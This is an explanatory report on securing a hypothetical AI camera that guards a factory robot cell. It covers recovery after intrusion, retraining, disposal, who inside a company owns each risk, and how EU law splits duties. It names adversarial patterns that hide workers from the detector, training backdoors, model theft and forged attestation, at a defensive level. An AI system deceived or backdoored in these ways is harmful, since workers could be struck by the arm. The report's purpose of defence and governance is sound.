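Next, the manufacturer revokes the camera's credentials, the keys and certificates it uses to identify itself to servers. Each camera has its own, so this does not affect the others. However, a camera that the server no longer accepts may be unable to download the update that would repair it, so the manufacturer needs another way to restore it, such as sending a technician to install signed software and new keys. If the intruder has copied the attestation key, he can forge evidence from that camera until the manufacturer replaces the key.

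The manufacturer also has to search the other 4,997 cameras for the same traces and fix the flaw in all of them with a signed update. Rollback protection, which makes cameras reject older versions, complicates recovery if the update is faulty, because the manufacturer then has to sign the previous software again under a new version number. It can limit the damage from a faulty update by updating perhaps 50 cameras first, but the rest remain vulnerable while they wait.

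None of these steps recovers a stolen model. Oesch and colleagues note that revocation can cut a device off from future updates and keys but cannot recall weights already extracted. If the manufacturer hides a different mark, called a watermark, in each camera's copy, it may be able to prove that a stolen copy is its own and identify the camera it came from. The thief can still use the copy in private to design patterns.

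### Why repairing a model takes longer

A programmer can often correct a software flaw by changing a few lines of code. But if a detector misses people in patterned jackets, the developers have to collect suitable images, retrain the model and quantize it again, because its behaviour depends on all its weights together. They also have to retrain the model if someone steals a copy. In a preliminary experiment with a simple network, Zhang and colleagues found that retraining with different settings was the only existing defence that helped against an attacker with a copy taken from another device, and they describe it as costly.

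The new model may also miss people whom the old one found, so the manufacturer has to repeat its tests with ordinary clothes as well as with patterns. At two minutes each, 299 test walks take about ten hours. Designing new patterns against the new model takes far longer. If the manufacturer claims that an expert failed to find a working pattern in three months, an expert has to spend another three months on the update before the manufacturer can claim the same for it.

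The European standard for AI security, ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), has separate principles for updates, monitoring and disposal. Organisations should treat a major update as a significant change to the system and reassess its security, according to a summary of the standard by the consultancy Management Solutions, *AI cybersecurity standard (ETSI EN 304 223)*. If an outside body certified the camera with the old model, the manufacturer must also check whether the certificate covers the new model.

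The factories need a temporary measure. They could run the arm slowly whenever the curtain's reset button is the only protection for someone inside. The manufacturer could also lower the detection threshold from 0.5 to 0.3, which changes the stored integer from 0 to −51. The camera will still detect everyone it detected before, but the arm will slow needlessly more often. This change will not help against a pattern that pushes the score below 0.3.

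### Devices that are offline or cannot receive updates

A device without a connection cannot send alarms or receive corrections, so its maker has to decide in advance what it may do alone. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security wants local protections to keep working when cloud services are unavailable. The hypothetical camera could run normally for 30 days after its last successful attestation and then let the arm move only slowly. Without such a limit, an intruder could avoid detection indefinitely by blocking the connection. A heart monitor has to keep working, so it should warn staff instead.

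A technician can bring signed updates on a storage device, carry the server's random number to the camera, and take the camera's answer back. But visits are expensive, and the evidence is out of date as soon as the technician leaves. arc42's *ETSI EN 304 223*, another summary of the European standard, mentions contingency plans for updates that an organisation cannot install immediately. For the camera, such a plan could include a separate network, a locked cabinet and a lower arm speed until the next planned stoppage.

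Some devices can never be corrected, perhaps because the flaw is in the chip or the new model does not fit in memory. The operator can then add protection around the device, replace it, or restrict it to tasks where a wrong answer does little harm, such as using a camera to count finished parts on a conveyor belt.

### When to reopen the risk assessment

A risk assessment is valid only for the device, use and surroundings the assessor considered. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends continuously updating an inventory of AI systems and linking it to the organisation's procedure for approving changes, so that a new AI function automatically triggers a review. The table gives examples for the invented camera.

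| Event | Example | What to reconsider |
|---|---|---|
| New attack | Researchers publish a quick way to unlock the camera's chip | The time and expertise needed to copy the model |
| New model | An update replaces the detector | All test results with people and patterns |
| New use | A factory also uses the camera to lock a door when a room appears empty | The possible harm, and who would gain from a wrong answer |
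| New site | A factory moves the camera to a cell without a light curtain | The fallback, since tape over the lens again has a risk of 5 |
| Incident | An intruder alters three cameras | The estimate that finding such a flaw takes up to six months |

Changes around the device are easy to overlook because its software stays the same. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that changes to a production process can make a model less accurate. For instance, if the robot starts handling shiny metal parts, reflections might cause the detector to make errors, but factory staff would not think of the new parts as a change to the camera.

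### Disposal

A discarded camera may contain the model, recordings of workers, network passwords and keys. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends that the organisation follow a formal procedure to erase the device, verify and document the erasure, and revoke the device's credentials. If the organisation doesn't revoke them, someone who finds the camera might be able to use it to log in to the manufacturer's server.

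Overwriting is an unreliable way to erase flash memory because many storage chips move data internally and may keep old copies. With cryptographic erasure, the device encrypts everything it stores from the start. At the end of its life it destroys only the key, which may be just 32 bytes long, and the remaining data become unreadable. This works only if no other copy of the key exists, so buyers have to ask for suitable hardware before they order. For very sensitive data, the Centre recommends physically destroying the storage.

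Lost and stolen devices need a faster response. The owner can immediately revoke the device's access and send a command to erase it. The command will not reach a device that a thief keeps offline, but revocation still works because it takes place on the server.

Erasing a camera mainly protects the factory's recordings and passwords. It does little to keep the model secret while thousands of other cameras contain the same model and anyone can buy one. The manufacturer also has training data to dispose of, which the European standard covers too. However, it should not delete the training images too early, because it may need them to retrain the detector for cameras still in use.

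## Who does what inside the company that makes the device?

In *Who is Responsible for Adversarial Defense?*, Gupta and Dasgupta (2021) observed that researchers kept proposing attacks and defences without settling who in a company should put the defences in place. They followed an input through a finished AI system and matched a defence and a profession to each point where an attacker could interfere. The last column adds examples from the invented camera.

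| Attack point | Defence | Who is responsible | Example on the invented camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Preprocessing | System and software developers | A patterned jacket |
| Sensor and other input or output devices | Testing and reliability | Operations staff (DevOps, AIOps, MLOps) | A sticker on the lens |
| Communication channel | Network defence, cryptography | Network and IT security | A false "empty" message to the robot |
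| Operating system | Intrusion detection, access control | Network and IT security | A replaced model file |
| Model structure | Formal methods | Data or machine learning scientists | A backdoor from training |
| Repeated trials by an attacker who learns from each one | Models that keep changing | Data or machine learning scientists, network staff | A worker who tries one pattern after another |

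Most of the assignments go to the people who can make the change. The sensor row is an exception. Gupta and Dasgupta connect it in their text with knowledge of hardware, devices and firmware, but in their table they assign it to the staff who release software and keep it running. Those staff cannot redesign a camera's housing or lock its debug port.

Gupta and Dasgupta thought adversarial attacks did not yet require much more than standard security practice. They argued that printing and photographing an image tends to destroy faint changes, that common filters detect stronger ones, and that an intruder who controls the server can change the output directly. But they expected the threat to grow, and called for a defence plan that brings together operations staff, software engineers and security experts. Their argument about faint changes has held up fairly well, but it doesn't cover large,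 visible patterns such as the umbrella pattern that brought down commercial camera drones in 2025.

For a device maker, the table has three serious gaps. It has no row for an attacker who buys a unit and reads out the model, so nobody has to prevent that. It doesn't mention the product owner, although adding the light curtain, the most effective precaution for the invented camera, is a decision about the whole product and its price. And it doesn't assign anyone to accept the remaining risk. *SecMLOps* (2026) partly fills the second gap by including in its list of roles a business stakeholder, such as the product owner, who sets the security strategy and policies for the AI system.

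### Developers, the security team, or both?

One position is that developers should own the security of their model because only they can change how it behaves. If a security analyst finds a pattern that hides people from the detector, a developer still has to collect new images and retrain it. Many choices that affect security also come long before there is anything to test. Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023) note in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* that most machine learning libraries default to image-processing functions that make evasion easier. Safer functions exist, but a model trained on images processed in one way needs substantial retraining before it works with images processed in another. The hypothetical camera shrinks every frame, so if a developer picks the shrinking function in the first week of the project, a security team that wants to change it a year later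 would need the model to be substantially retrained.

Musser and colleagues summarise a July 2022 workshop with experts from industry, universities, law and government. They warn companies against "outsourcing" security to a separate team, and want specialists in adversarial machine learning to take part in every stage of development. Specialists could still do much of the security work under this advice.

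The usual reply is that developers lack both the training and the incentives. In their guide *AI Product Security*, Isaac and Reno (2023), both Ericsson employees, write that security is probably the last thing on a data scientist's mind and that a company cannot expect a whole team to train as security professionals. Companies also tend to reward developers for accuracy and finishing on time. Musser and colleagues concede this point, describing a fixation on small improvements in performance figures across universities, industry and government.

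Others would therefore make the security team responsible. Its members know how intruders work, can apply the same standard to every product, and are less likely to stop testing when the results look good. They would probably also think of the update server and the tape over the lens, which a developer concentrating on the detector might overlook. But most security teams know little about machine learning, and Musser and colleagues caution against giving them this work without extra training and resources. A security team also cannot retrain the model or pay for a light curtain, so it could do little about the risk beyond reporting it.

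The remaining position is to share the work but name one owner for each risk. The main argument for this is that attacks cross the boundaries between teams. Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) point out in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* that a backdoor can enter while one team collects data, that the company has to stop it there or during training, and that the damage appears only once the product is in use. A named owner follows the risk through these stages and makes sure that somebody does the work. The danger is that each team leaves the shared work to the others, and naming an owner does not prevent this if the owner has no say over time or money.

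Sharing the work among teams, with a named owner for each part, suits the invented camera best. Developers have to deal with patterned jackets, firmware engineers with the unsigned model file, and the product owner with the missing fallback. No single team could handle all three. This view is based on reasoning and interviews, though, because none of these sources compares companies that divide the work differently.

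### What practitioners report

Mink and colleagues offer the most detailed evidence of what happens when nobody has clear responsibility. Through a freelancing platform, they recruited and interviewed 21 people who develop machine learning models or prepare the data for them. Nearly half had never heard of adversarial machine learning. Only one had implemented a defence against adversarial attacks, one had tested a model for them before release, and nobody monitored deployed models for them. Only one worked at a company with a team dedicated to the subject.

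When asked who should protect the models, several participants named somebody else: the security programmer, the web developers, the IT staff or the owner of the company. Others took precautions without being told to, out of a sense of duty. One had removed private information from the data because it seemed right. Such people are valuable, but a company that relies on them loses those precautions when they change jobs.

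The interviews also show that the teams knew little about each other's work. Data scientists were unsure how colleagues had collected or checked the data, and one manager said that his team had never worked on a project with the security team. The sample is small and freelancers may not be typical, so the study is better evidence of how defences get lost than of how often they do.

Earlier studies found similar problems. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed the developer in charge of the models and the person responsible for security at each of 28 organisations. Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to protect their AI systems. Only six of the 28, all large organisations or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to the problem. Many security analysts assumed that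 popular machine learning libraries were already secure against adversarial manipulation, because they expected large companies to have tested these libraries as they would test ordinary software. A developer might therefore rely on the security team to check a library when the security team is relying on the publisher to have done so.

No organisation in that study chose physical adversarial examples as the attack that would hurt it most. Kumar and colleagues suggest this may be because none of the organisations made things like cars or drones. The maker of the hypothetical camera should therefore not adopt those organisations' priorities.

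*Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) reports on 15 interviews. In 13 of them, participants mentioned defences, always including ordinary ones such as passwords or encryption. Defences specific to machine learning came up in eight interviews, but participants often treated them as a normal part of building a model rather than as security. So a company could have a useful precaution that nobody has recorded as a security measure, and a developer might remove it to save memory.

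In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) describe an earlier study of 72 participants by Boenisch and colleagues, which found low awareness of security and privacy threats because functionality came first. For their own study, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues surveyed 12 professionals and had 15 students try two hacking exercises that involved influencing a model through its training data.

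Among the professionals, a background in security was correlated with concern about attacks on AI, while a background in machine learning was not. The statistics are too weak to make this a strong argument against leaving security to developers alone. Kakkad and colleagues ran six tests and counted a p-value below 0.05 as a correlation. The p-values were 0.017 and 0.035 for security education and experience, and 0.101 and 0.056 for machine learning. With 12 people, one different answer could move a result across the threshold. If the tests were independent, six of them would also produce at least one false correlation 26% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶). A common correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.008, and only the result for a background in privacy would pass.

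The finding is still plausible, because *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, a larger survey of 139 practitioners, found that prior knowledge of machine learning security influences how people see the threat. The students' answers suggest that this knowledge can be taught, since more of them disagreed with the statement that machine learning and security are unrelated after doing the exercises. Most of the students were already security specialists, so the exercises might work less well on developers.

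Studies of the people who build devices are rarer. *We just did not have that on the embedded system* (2025) analysed entries to an embedded security competition in 2023 and 2024 and interviewed participants, who knew basic security concepts but had trouble applying them to microcontrollers. *An Empirical Study of the TianoCore Community* (2026) examined practitioners who work with a widely used open-source project for the firmware that starts computers. They gave security high priority, but much of their work was manual and varied between organisations. Larger teams had more orderly procedures, and team size mattered more than individual experience. A small camera maker therefore cannot count on one experienced engineer to make up for missing procedures.

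*Exploring CoCo Challenges in ML Engineering Teams* (2026), an interview study in the semiconductor industry, found that job titles don't reliably show who does what. Algorithm developers often did the work of machine learning engineers, and one participant said that data scientists handled everything from extracting the data to building the model. A table of duties should therefore name people or tasks, because a company may not have anyone with the title "ML engineer".

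Some developers interviewed for *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) said they did not know who was accountable for the security of code written by an AI coding assistant. The camera's maker could adopt a simple rule that whoever approves the code is accountable for its security.

### Assigning an owner to each risk

The OWASP AI Exchange recommends deciding who is responsible for addressing each relevant threat. The guide also suggests drawing the flow of data and actions through the system and assigning an owner to every item along the way, such as a dataset or a model. The company records each risk in a register with its severity, treatment, owner and status.

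Owners of items and owners of threats can conflict. In the invented camera, developers choose the detection threshold, firmware engineers store it, and the product owner answers customers who complain that the arm slows too often. If each of them looks after only their own part, nobody may think to include the threshold in the signed package, and an intruder could then change it. The owner of the threat "somebody stops the camera from reporting people" would have reason to ask about the threshold, the model file and the lens together. When an item's owner and a threat's owner disagree, the threat's owner should make the final decision.

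OWASP AI Exchange's *1. General controls* makes the company's security programme responsible for threats specific to AI, but notes that technical teams usually depend on AI engineers for precautions against them. It advises against a separate security process for AI and recommends putting data scientists and software engineers in the same team. This amounts to the shared arrangement, with the security programme making sure every threat has an owner. If a chip supplier has to make the fix, someone inside the company still needs to own the risk and request the fix.

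A RACI matrix is a common way to record who does what. Software Improvement Group's *4. AI governance* explains that the four letters stand for who is responsible for doing the task, who is accountable for the outcome, who is consulted and who is kept informed. The table below uses plainer words for the first three roles and applies them to the invented camera. "Does" means carrying out the work, "decides" means answering for the outcome, and "consulted" means someone who must be asked before the decision. Each stage has one decision-maker.

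| Stage | Developer | Product owner | Security team | Hardware or firmware engineer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Consulted on what a detector can achieve | Decides on functions, budget and fallback | Does the threat rating | Does the selection of chip and light curtain |
| Training | Does the training and decides on data and methods | Consulted on losses of accuracy | Consulted on threats and data sources | Consulted on memory limits |
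| Integration | Does the quantization and tests the 8-bit model | Consulted if the camera becomes slower or dearer | Consulted on keys and signatures | Does the firmware and decides how to protect it |
| Release | Consulted on test results | Decides, except on severe safety risks | Does the final tests and states the remaining risk | Consulted on the locks and the light curtain |
| Operation | Does the retraining | Consulted on measures that slow production | Does the monitoring and decides on urgent measures | Does the firmware corrections |
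| Disposal | Does the archiving or deletion of training images | Decides when support ends | Does the revocation of credentials | Does the erasure function |

At each stage, whoever can best judge the consequences makes the decision. Developers decide during training because the choices are technical and still fairly easy to reverse. In operation, the security team decides because it has to be able to block a compromised camera at night without waiting for a meeting. The product owner decides on an update with a new detector because it counts as a release.

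The security team should also hold the key that signs updates and use it only after the decision to release. That way, neither a developer nor the product owner can ship software alone, and neither can an attacker who takes over a developer's computer.

### Where handovers fail

Between design and training, the product owner gives the developers their requirements. If these cover accuracy and speed but not attacks, the developers could deliver a detector that meets every target and still misses anyone in a patterned jacket. A better requirement would set a testable limit on how often a pattern may hide its wearer and a minimum detection rate for people in ordinary clothes.

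Galinkin (2022), in *Towards a Responsible AI Development Lifecycle*, recommends reviewing the design before listing threats, because the list can't be sensibly limited until people know what the system will do. One of his questions is which actions follow automatically from the model's predictions. In the hypothetical camera example, the arm keeps its speed whenever the model reports an empty cell, so reviewers should next consider a fallback.

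When requirements come late, a company can also break promises to customers. Isaac and Reno describe a sales team that demonstrates a successful prototype before anyone has assessed it. The assessment then finds that the model uses sensitive data such as gender and age, and that without those data it performs far below the promised level. The camera maker could make the same mistake by demonstrating a robot cell without a light curtain. With the curtain installed, the arm slows for everyone who enters, and the factory may not reach the output it was promised.

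The model passes from one team to another between training and integration, and it often changes along the way. The developers may have tested a 32-bit model with one method of shrinking images, while the camera runs an 8-bit version with a different method. The test results then describe a different model from the one customers use. To prevent this, the developers should hand over the model, the preprocessing code and the threshold as one versioned package, and repeat the tests on the camera itself.

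This handover could also explain why the invented camera checks the signature of its program but not of its model. The practitioners in the TianoCore study considered flaws in the bootloader, the program that starts the rest of the software, the most urgent threat to firmware. An engineer who shares that view might protect the start-up code carefully but treat the model file as mere data. The developers might assume that the firmware protects everything on the device. Isaac and Reno write that a typical mistake in AI projects is to assume that another team will take care of security, and they want companies to document who is responsible.

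The security team receives the finished camera between integration and release. The team needs units from the production line, because engineers often leave the debug port open on prototypes, and testing a prototype reveals little about the lock that customers will get. The test walks are quick, but the team needs the final detector three months before the release date if an expert is to spend three months searching for a working pattern.

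After release, the project team often breaks up as developers move to the next product, and nobody has a budget for retraining the detector when a new pattern appears. Some practitioners interviewed by Mink and colleagues relied on customers to report errors, but the camera's customers would report only false alarms, not missed workers. The product owner should therefore reserve developers' time for the camera before it ships and keep the training images and software needed to build a new version.

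The end of support is also a handover, but nobody takes over from the manufacturer. If the product owner announces the date only after the last engineer who knows the firmware has left, there may be no one to prepare a final update. The company should set the date while it can still afford the work needed before support ends.

### Who signs when the release date presses?

Suppose the developers deliver the final detector three weeks before the planned release instead of three months. The security team completes all 299 test walks without a failure, but its expert has had only three weeks to design patterns. The report can truthfully state that the camera passed, and a busy manager will probably stop reading there.

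The evidence is nevertheless much weaker, because three weeks of unsuccessful work cannot rule out a pattern that takes four weeks to design. Where only the camera protects a worker, as after a premature reset of the light curtain, that possibility raises the TARA rating from 3 to 5. The rating rises even though the camera is the same, because the lower rating depended on a test that the delay has cut short.

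One engineer interviewed by Mink and colleagues said that tight schedules left neither time nor energy to develop security defences. *Challenges in Developing Secure Software* (2025), an interview study in the German software industry, found that security is hard to finance because managers and customers know little about it, and that it then competes with functions customers can see. The person who signs off on the remaining risk may therefore be among those who understand it least.

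The product owner is a natural candidate to accept risks, because doing so is a business decision as well as a technical one. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* also leaves it to management to decide whether a risk is acceptable, since management can also change the larger system around the model. But a product owner faces the consequences of a missed deadline immediately, while an injury may never happen, or may happen years later under a successor, so the product owner has reason to accept too much risk. A security team with the final say would have reason to refuse too often, because it would share the blame for an accident but not the loss from a delay.

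A person who answers for both income and accidents, such as the managing director, should sign for any risk that could kill someone. The product owner can sign for lesser risks, including theft of the model. In both cases, the security team should write the statement of the remaining risk, and the product owner should be able to comment on it but not change it.

The statement should describe the consequence in ordinary language. "Residual risk 5" means little to a managing director, who is much less likely to sign without thinking if the statement reads, "A worker who is still in the cell when a colleague presses the reset button could be struck at full speed, and we have looked for ways to cause this for only three weeks." The statement should also list the conditions on which the rating depends, such as the locked cabinet, and give a date when the acceptance expires. Without that date,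 a decision made under pressure for one release may apply to every later one without anyone noticing.

Instead of shipping the camera as planned or waiting, the managing director could release it on time in a version that always tells the arm to move slowly enough to avoid serious injury. A signed update would lift the restriction once the expert has had the full three months. Customers would at first get less than they had hoped for, and some might cancel. The company can estimate that loss, but not the loss from an attack that nobody has had time to look for.

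In a small company, the product owner may also be the managing director, and one engineer may write the firmware and test its security. Kumar and colleagues found organisations where the same person built the models and protected the infrastructure. Listing duties under different roles in a table does not separate them when one person fills those roles. The company can still ask an outsider to test the finished camera and write the statement of remaining risk, so that at least one person involved has no stake in the release date.

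## How is responsibility split between suppliers, device makers and operators?

A device maker rarely builds every part of its product. Suppose the manufacturer of the invented camera buys its detector from a specialist company instead of training one. The camera's safety then depends on at least four organisations, and each has information and controls that the others lack.

| Organisation | What it can see | What it can change |
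|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | The chip's design and its known hardware flaws | The start-up code in new chips, and the accelerator's driver |
| Model supplier | The training images, the training method and its own test results | The weights, by retraining |
| Device maker | The firmware, the 8-bit model on the chip, and signals from cameras that are online | The threshold, the signature checks, the fallback and the updates |
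| Factory | The robot cell, the lighting, the workers, and who has a key to the cabinet | The camera's position, the network, the arm's speed and the light curtain |

If a pattern hides a worker from the detector, the factory may notice first, but only the supplier can retrain the detector, and the supplier has never seen the cell. The device maker has to pass the factory's report to the supplier, then test and sign the new model. This could take months, and until it is done, the factory can protect its workers only by changing the cell.

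### What a buyer delegates

*Security Risks of AI Hardware for Personal and Edge Computing Devices* (2024), by the security consultancy NCC Group, warns that owners implicitly delegate security responsibilities to their vendors and should find out which ones. The warning mainly concerns closed devices, whose manufacturer chooses and controls the AI service. Owners of these devices depend on the vendor to find and fix flaws, have difficulty getting an independent opinion, and can't switch products quickly. NCC Group gives the example of a company that wants to switch web browsers until a serious flaw in its current one is fixed.

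The hypothetical camera is closed in this sense, partly because the signature check that stops an intruder from installing their own detector also stops the factory from installing a better one.

When many companies depend on one product, a single flaw can also spread widely. NCC Group cites the backdoor discovered in 2024 in XZ Utils, a compression tool for Linux. The damage was limited because only certain versions contained the backdoor and many Linux distributions had not adopted those versions. If several camera makers bought the same detector, a backdoor in it could reach all their customers.

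NCC Group took most of its examples from cloud services and ordinary software, and had not yet seen the risks of depending on one vendor occur in AI. Google commissioned the analysis and sells AI services that closed devices can block, so it had an interest in the comparison between closed and open devices. But the point about delegation doesn't depend on that comparison, because a factory that can't inspect a model has to trust someone else to do it.

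The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security says edge AI places more responsibility for security, safety and resilience on the organisation that deploys it. That organisation should check third-party software and pre-trained models before using them, which includes looking for known flaws, reviewing the supplier and verifying each file's hash or signature. It should also keep a software bill of materials, a list of the software components and their versions, and where possible a similar list for models that records their origin. It should be ready to replace, disable or isolate any component that turns out to be unsafe.

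The two positions are compatible. A factory can delegate the work of securing the detector, but the robot arm can still injure the factory's staff. The harder problem is that a buyer can check little. It can use a hash to confirm that a file is the one the supplier released, and a bill of materials can show which public model the supplier started from, but neither reveals a backdoor. The factory has most influence before it buys, when it can still insist on test results, updates until a set date, and a way to run the cell safely without the AI.

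### Whom experts hold responsible

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts who should deal with 24 risks from AI, including attacks on the security of AI systems. The experts answered anonymously in three rounds in late 2025 and read one another's reasons between rounds, a process known as the Delphi method. For risks in their own field, they rated seven kinds of actor from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). The ratings were meant to reflect who ought to act, who is able to, and who contributes to the harm.

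Developers of general-purpose models received median ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks. Governments, regulators and standards bodies received similarly high ratings for most of them. Users and other affected people, whom the experts considered the most vulnerable, mostly received 2 or 3.

One expert called it wrong-headed to make model developers responsible for security, writing, "The model is not where the vulnerability is". The expert argued that the vulnerability lies in the system around the model, and that whoever deploys the model has to manage it. A developer who also runs the model as a service is a deployer and has the same duties. The expert added that it is difficult to hold even ordinary software vendors responsible for flaws in their products.

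Another expert did find a weakness in the model itself, saying that language models don't separate an administrator's prompts from a user's and that protection therefore has to come from external safeguards, which sometimes fail. This contradicts the dissenter's view of where the weakness lies, but the remedy is similar because someone other than the model's developer may have to build those safeguards.

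In the invented camera example, the dissenter is partly right, because the model supplier can't install the light curtain or make the camera check signatures. But an attack with a patterned jacket exploits the model's weights, which only the supplier can retrain. The supplier also knows which patterns the training included. If it didn't share this, the camera maker would have to find the detector's weaknesses by trial and error.

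The study records experts' opinions about who should act, but doesn't test which division of work prevents more attacks. The high ratings also went to developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, whereas a person detector is a specialised model. Saeri and colleagues' point about incentives is more useful for devices. They observe that the actors most responsible for reducing a risk are often not the ones it harms. For example, if a worker in the robot cell lost a hand, the only consequence for the model supplier might be one fewer customer.

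### Roles in standards and guidance

The European standard ETSI EN 304 223 builds on the British government's voluntary AI cyber security code of practice, published in 2025, and uses the same five roles.

| Role | Meaning | In the invented camera's case |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Creates or adapts a model or AI system | The model supplier, and the camera maker, which quantizes the model |
| System operator | Deploys an AI system in its own infrastructure | The factory |
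| Data custodian | Controls access to data and their integrity | The supplier for training images, the factory for its recordings |
| End-user | Uses the system | Staff who set up and supervise the robot cell |
| Affected entity | Feels the effects without using the system | A visitor who walks through the cell |

One company can hold several roles. The list has no separate role for a chip maker or for a company that sells a device but doesn't run it, so the camera maker and the factory should agree in writing which of them performs each duty. Under the British code, developers and operators may use a poorly documented model, but they should be able to justify the decision and take measures against the risk.

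The US and Australian cyber security agencies and their partners wrote their principles for AI in industrial control mainly for operators. They advise operators to have suppliers disclose the AI in their products, and to specify in the contract how a supplier may use plant data. Without this disclosure, an operator might not learn that an update had added an AI function to a controller. The agencies also insist that people, not AI, remain responsible for safety.

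### The Cyber Resilience Act

Unlike guidance, the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) is binding. It covers hardware and software that connect, even indirectly, to another device or a network. It places most duties on the manufacturer, which it defines as whoever markets the product under its own name, even if another company designed or built it. For the hypothetical camera, the manufacturer is the device maker, regardless of who supplied the detector.

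The manufacturer must assess the product's security risks and take the results into account from planning to maintenance. The assessment must cover the product's intended purpose, foreseeable use and operating environment, and how long people will use it. The manufacturer must keep the assessment up to date and include it in the technical documentation, which authorities can demand to see.

The Act defines risk by the size of a loss and the likelihood of an incident, so a camera maker that has used TARA should explain how it derives likelihood from feasibility. For instance, it could treat every highly feasible attack as likely unless it can show that nobody would benefit from it.

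The manufacturer must also meet any listed security requirements that the assessment shows are relevant. One requirement on the list is to protect stored data, programs and settings against unauthorised changes. The manufacturer of the invented camera would find it hard to justify the unsigned model file in its first design, a risk it had rated 4.

**Components.** Manufacturers must take due care that third-party components, including free open-source software, do not compromise the product. A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must report it to whoever makes or maintains that component, deal with it in its own product, and share any fix it develops. It must also keep a software bill of materials that covers at least the top-level components.

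A supplier that sells its detector as a separate software product can itself be a manufacturer under the Act. It then has to give the camera maker the information needed to integrate the detector securely. The publisher of a free detector in a public collection generally has no manufacturer's duties if it earns nothing from the detector. In that case, the camera maker has to do all the checking and may have nobody to ask for a correction.

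**Support.** The manufacturer must deal with vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected time in use if that is shorter. Products that people are likely to use for longer need longer support, and the Act's preamble gives industrial control systems as an example. Buyers must be able to see the month and year support ends. Each security update must remain available for at least ten years, or until support ends if that is later.

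Suppose the camera maker promises ten years of support, but its contract with the model supplier lasts three. After that contract ends, it may be impossible to retrain the detector unless the maker has acquired the training images and code, and the right to use them. The European Union lets manufacturers consider the support periods of core components when they set their own, but the period must still reflect how long people will use the product. A camera maker should therefore negotiate support for the model before it announces how long it will support the camera.

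The Act also requires manufacturers to provide security updates separately from new functions where technically feasible. This may not be feasible for a retrained detector, because the correction can't be separated from the rest of the model.

**Operators.** The Act gives the factory almost no duties, but it assumes that somebody will install the product properly, maintain it and apply the updates. The manufacturer must provide instructions for this and warn of foreseeable circumstances that could create significant security risks. The instructions for the invented camera should therefore tell the factory to install a light curtain and keep the cabinet locked. The manufacturer is still responsible after giving such a warning, because its risk assessment must cover foreseeable use as well as recommended use.

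**Products outside the Act.** The Act excludes medical devices, motor vehicles covered by the EU's type-approval rules, certified aviation products and marine equipment, all of which have their own rules. It also excludes products made exclusively for defence or national security, and spare parts that replace identical components. Makers of industrial machinery must meet both the Act's requirements and those of the EU's machinery regulation, which covers the reliability of control systems and their protection against corruption.

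Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027. Products already on the market by then come under these rules only after a substantial modification, such as a change that affects their compliance or gives them a new purpose. As of 27 July 2026, the EU had not yet recognised any technical standard that manufacturers could use as a shortcut to demonstrating compliance, according to an unofficial guide, cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026).

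### When the device counts as high-risk AI

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI systems. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against manipulated training data, manipulated pre-trained components, inputs designed to mislead a model, and attacks on confidentiality. Providers are the companies that develop such systems, or have them developed, and sell them under their own name.

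Under Article 25, the provider's duties pass to anyone who puts their own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. Suppose the manufacturer had sold the hypothetical camera only for counting parts on a conveyor belt, and a factory used it to slow a robot arm. If that use is high-risk, the factory becomes the provider, even though it can't inspect the model's weights.

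The same article requires a written agreement between the provider and its component suppliers that sets out the information, capabilities and technical access the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. A camera maker could use this agreement to obtain the detector's test results and a promise to retrain it, and should do so even if the camera turns out not to be high-risk.

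The European Union has linked the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act so that manufacturers don't have to prove cybersecurity twice. A high-risk product that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements also satisfies the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act, if its declaration of conformity shows the level of protection that Article 15 requires. The manufacturer must still show separately that the system is accurate and robust. The Cyber Resilience Act's preamble says the risk assessment for such a product should cover data poisoning and adversarial attacks.

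The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the AI Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already come under EU safety rules. A maker of such products may therefore have to comply with the Cyber Resilience Act in full for nearly eight months before the high-risk duties apply.

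### Who pays for an injury

The EU's new Product Liability Directive determines who must compensate people harmed by defective products. It treats software, including AI, as a product. Injured people don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, but they must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Courts can presume a defect in some situations, such as when a manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence after a court orders it to.

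A manufacturer can often defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after the product left its control. The law firm Freshfields notes that this defence is generally unavailable for certain defects, which under the directive include those caused by software updates the manufacturer controls or by its failure to supply updates needed for safety. If somebody publishes a pattern that hides people from the hypothetical camera, the manufacturer could be liable for failing to respond, even though nobody knew of the pattern when it sold the camera.

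The new rules cover products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The table puts this date beside the others.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Reporting under the Cyber Resilience Act, including for products already on the market |
| 9 December 2026 | New liability rules for products placed on the market from this date |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for listed high-risk uses |
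| 11 December 2027 | The rest of the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for high-risk AI in products under EU safety rules |

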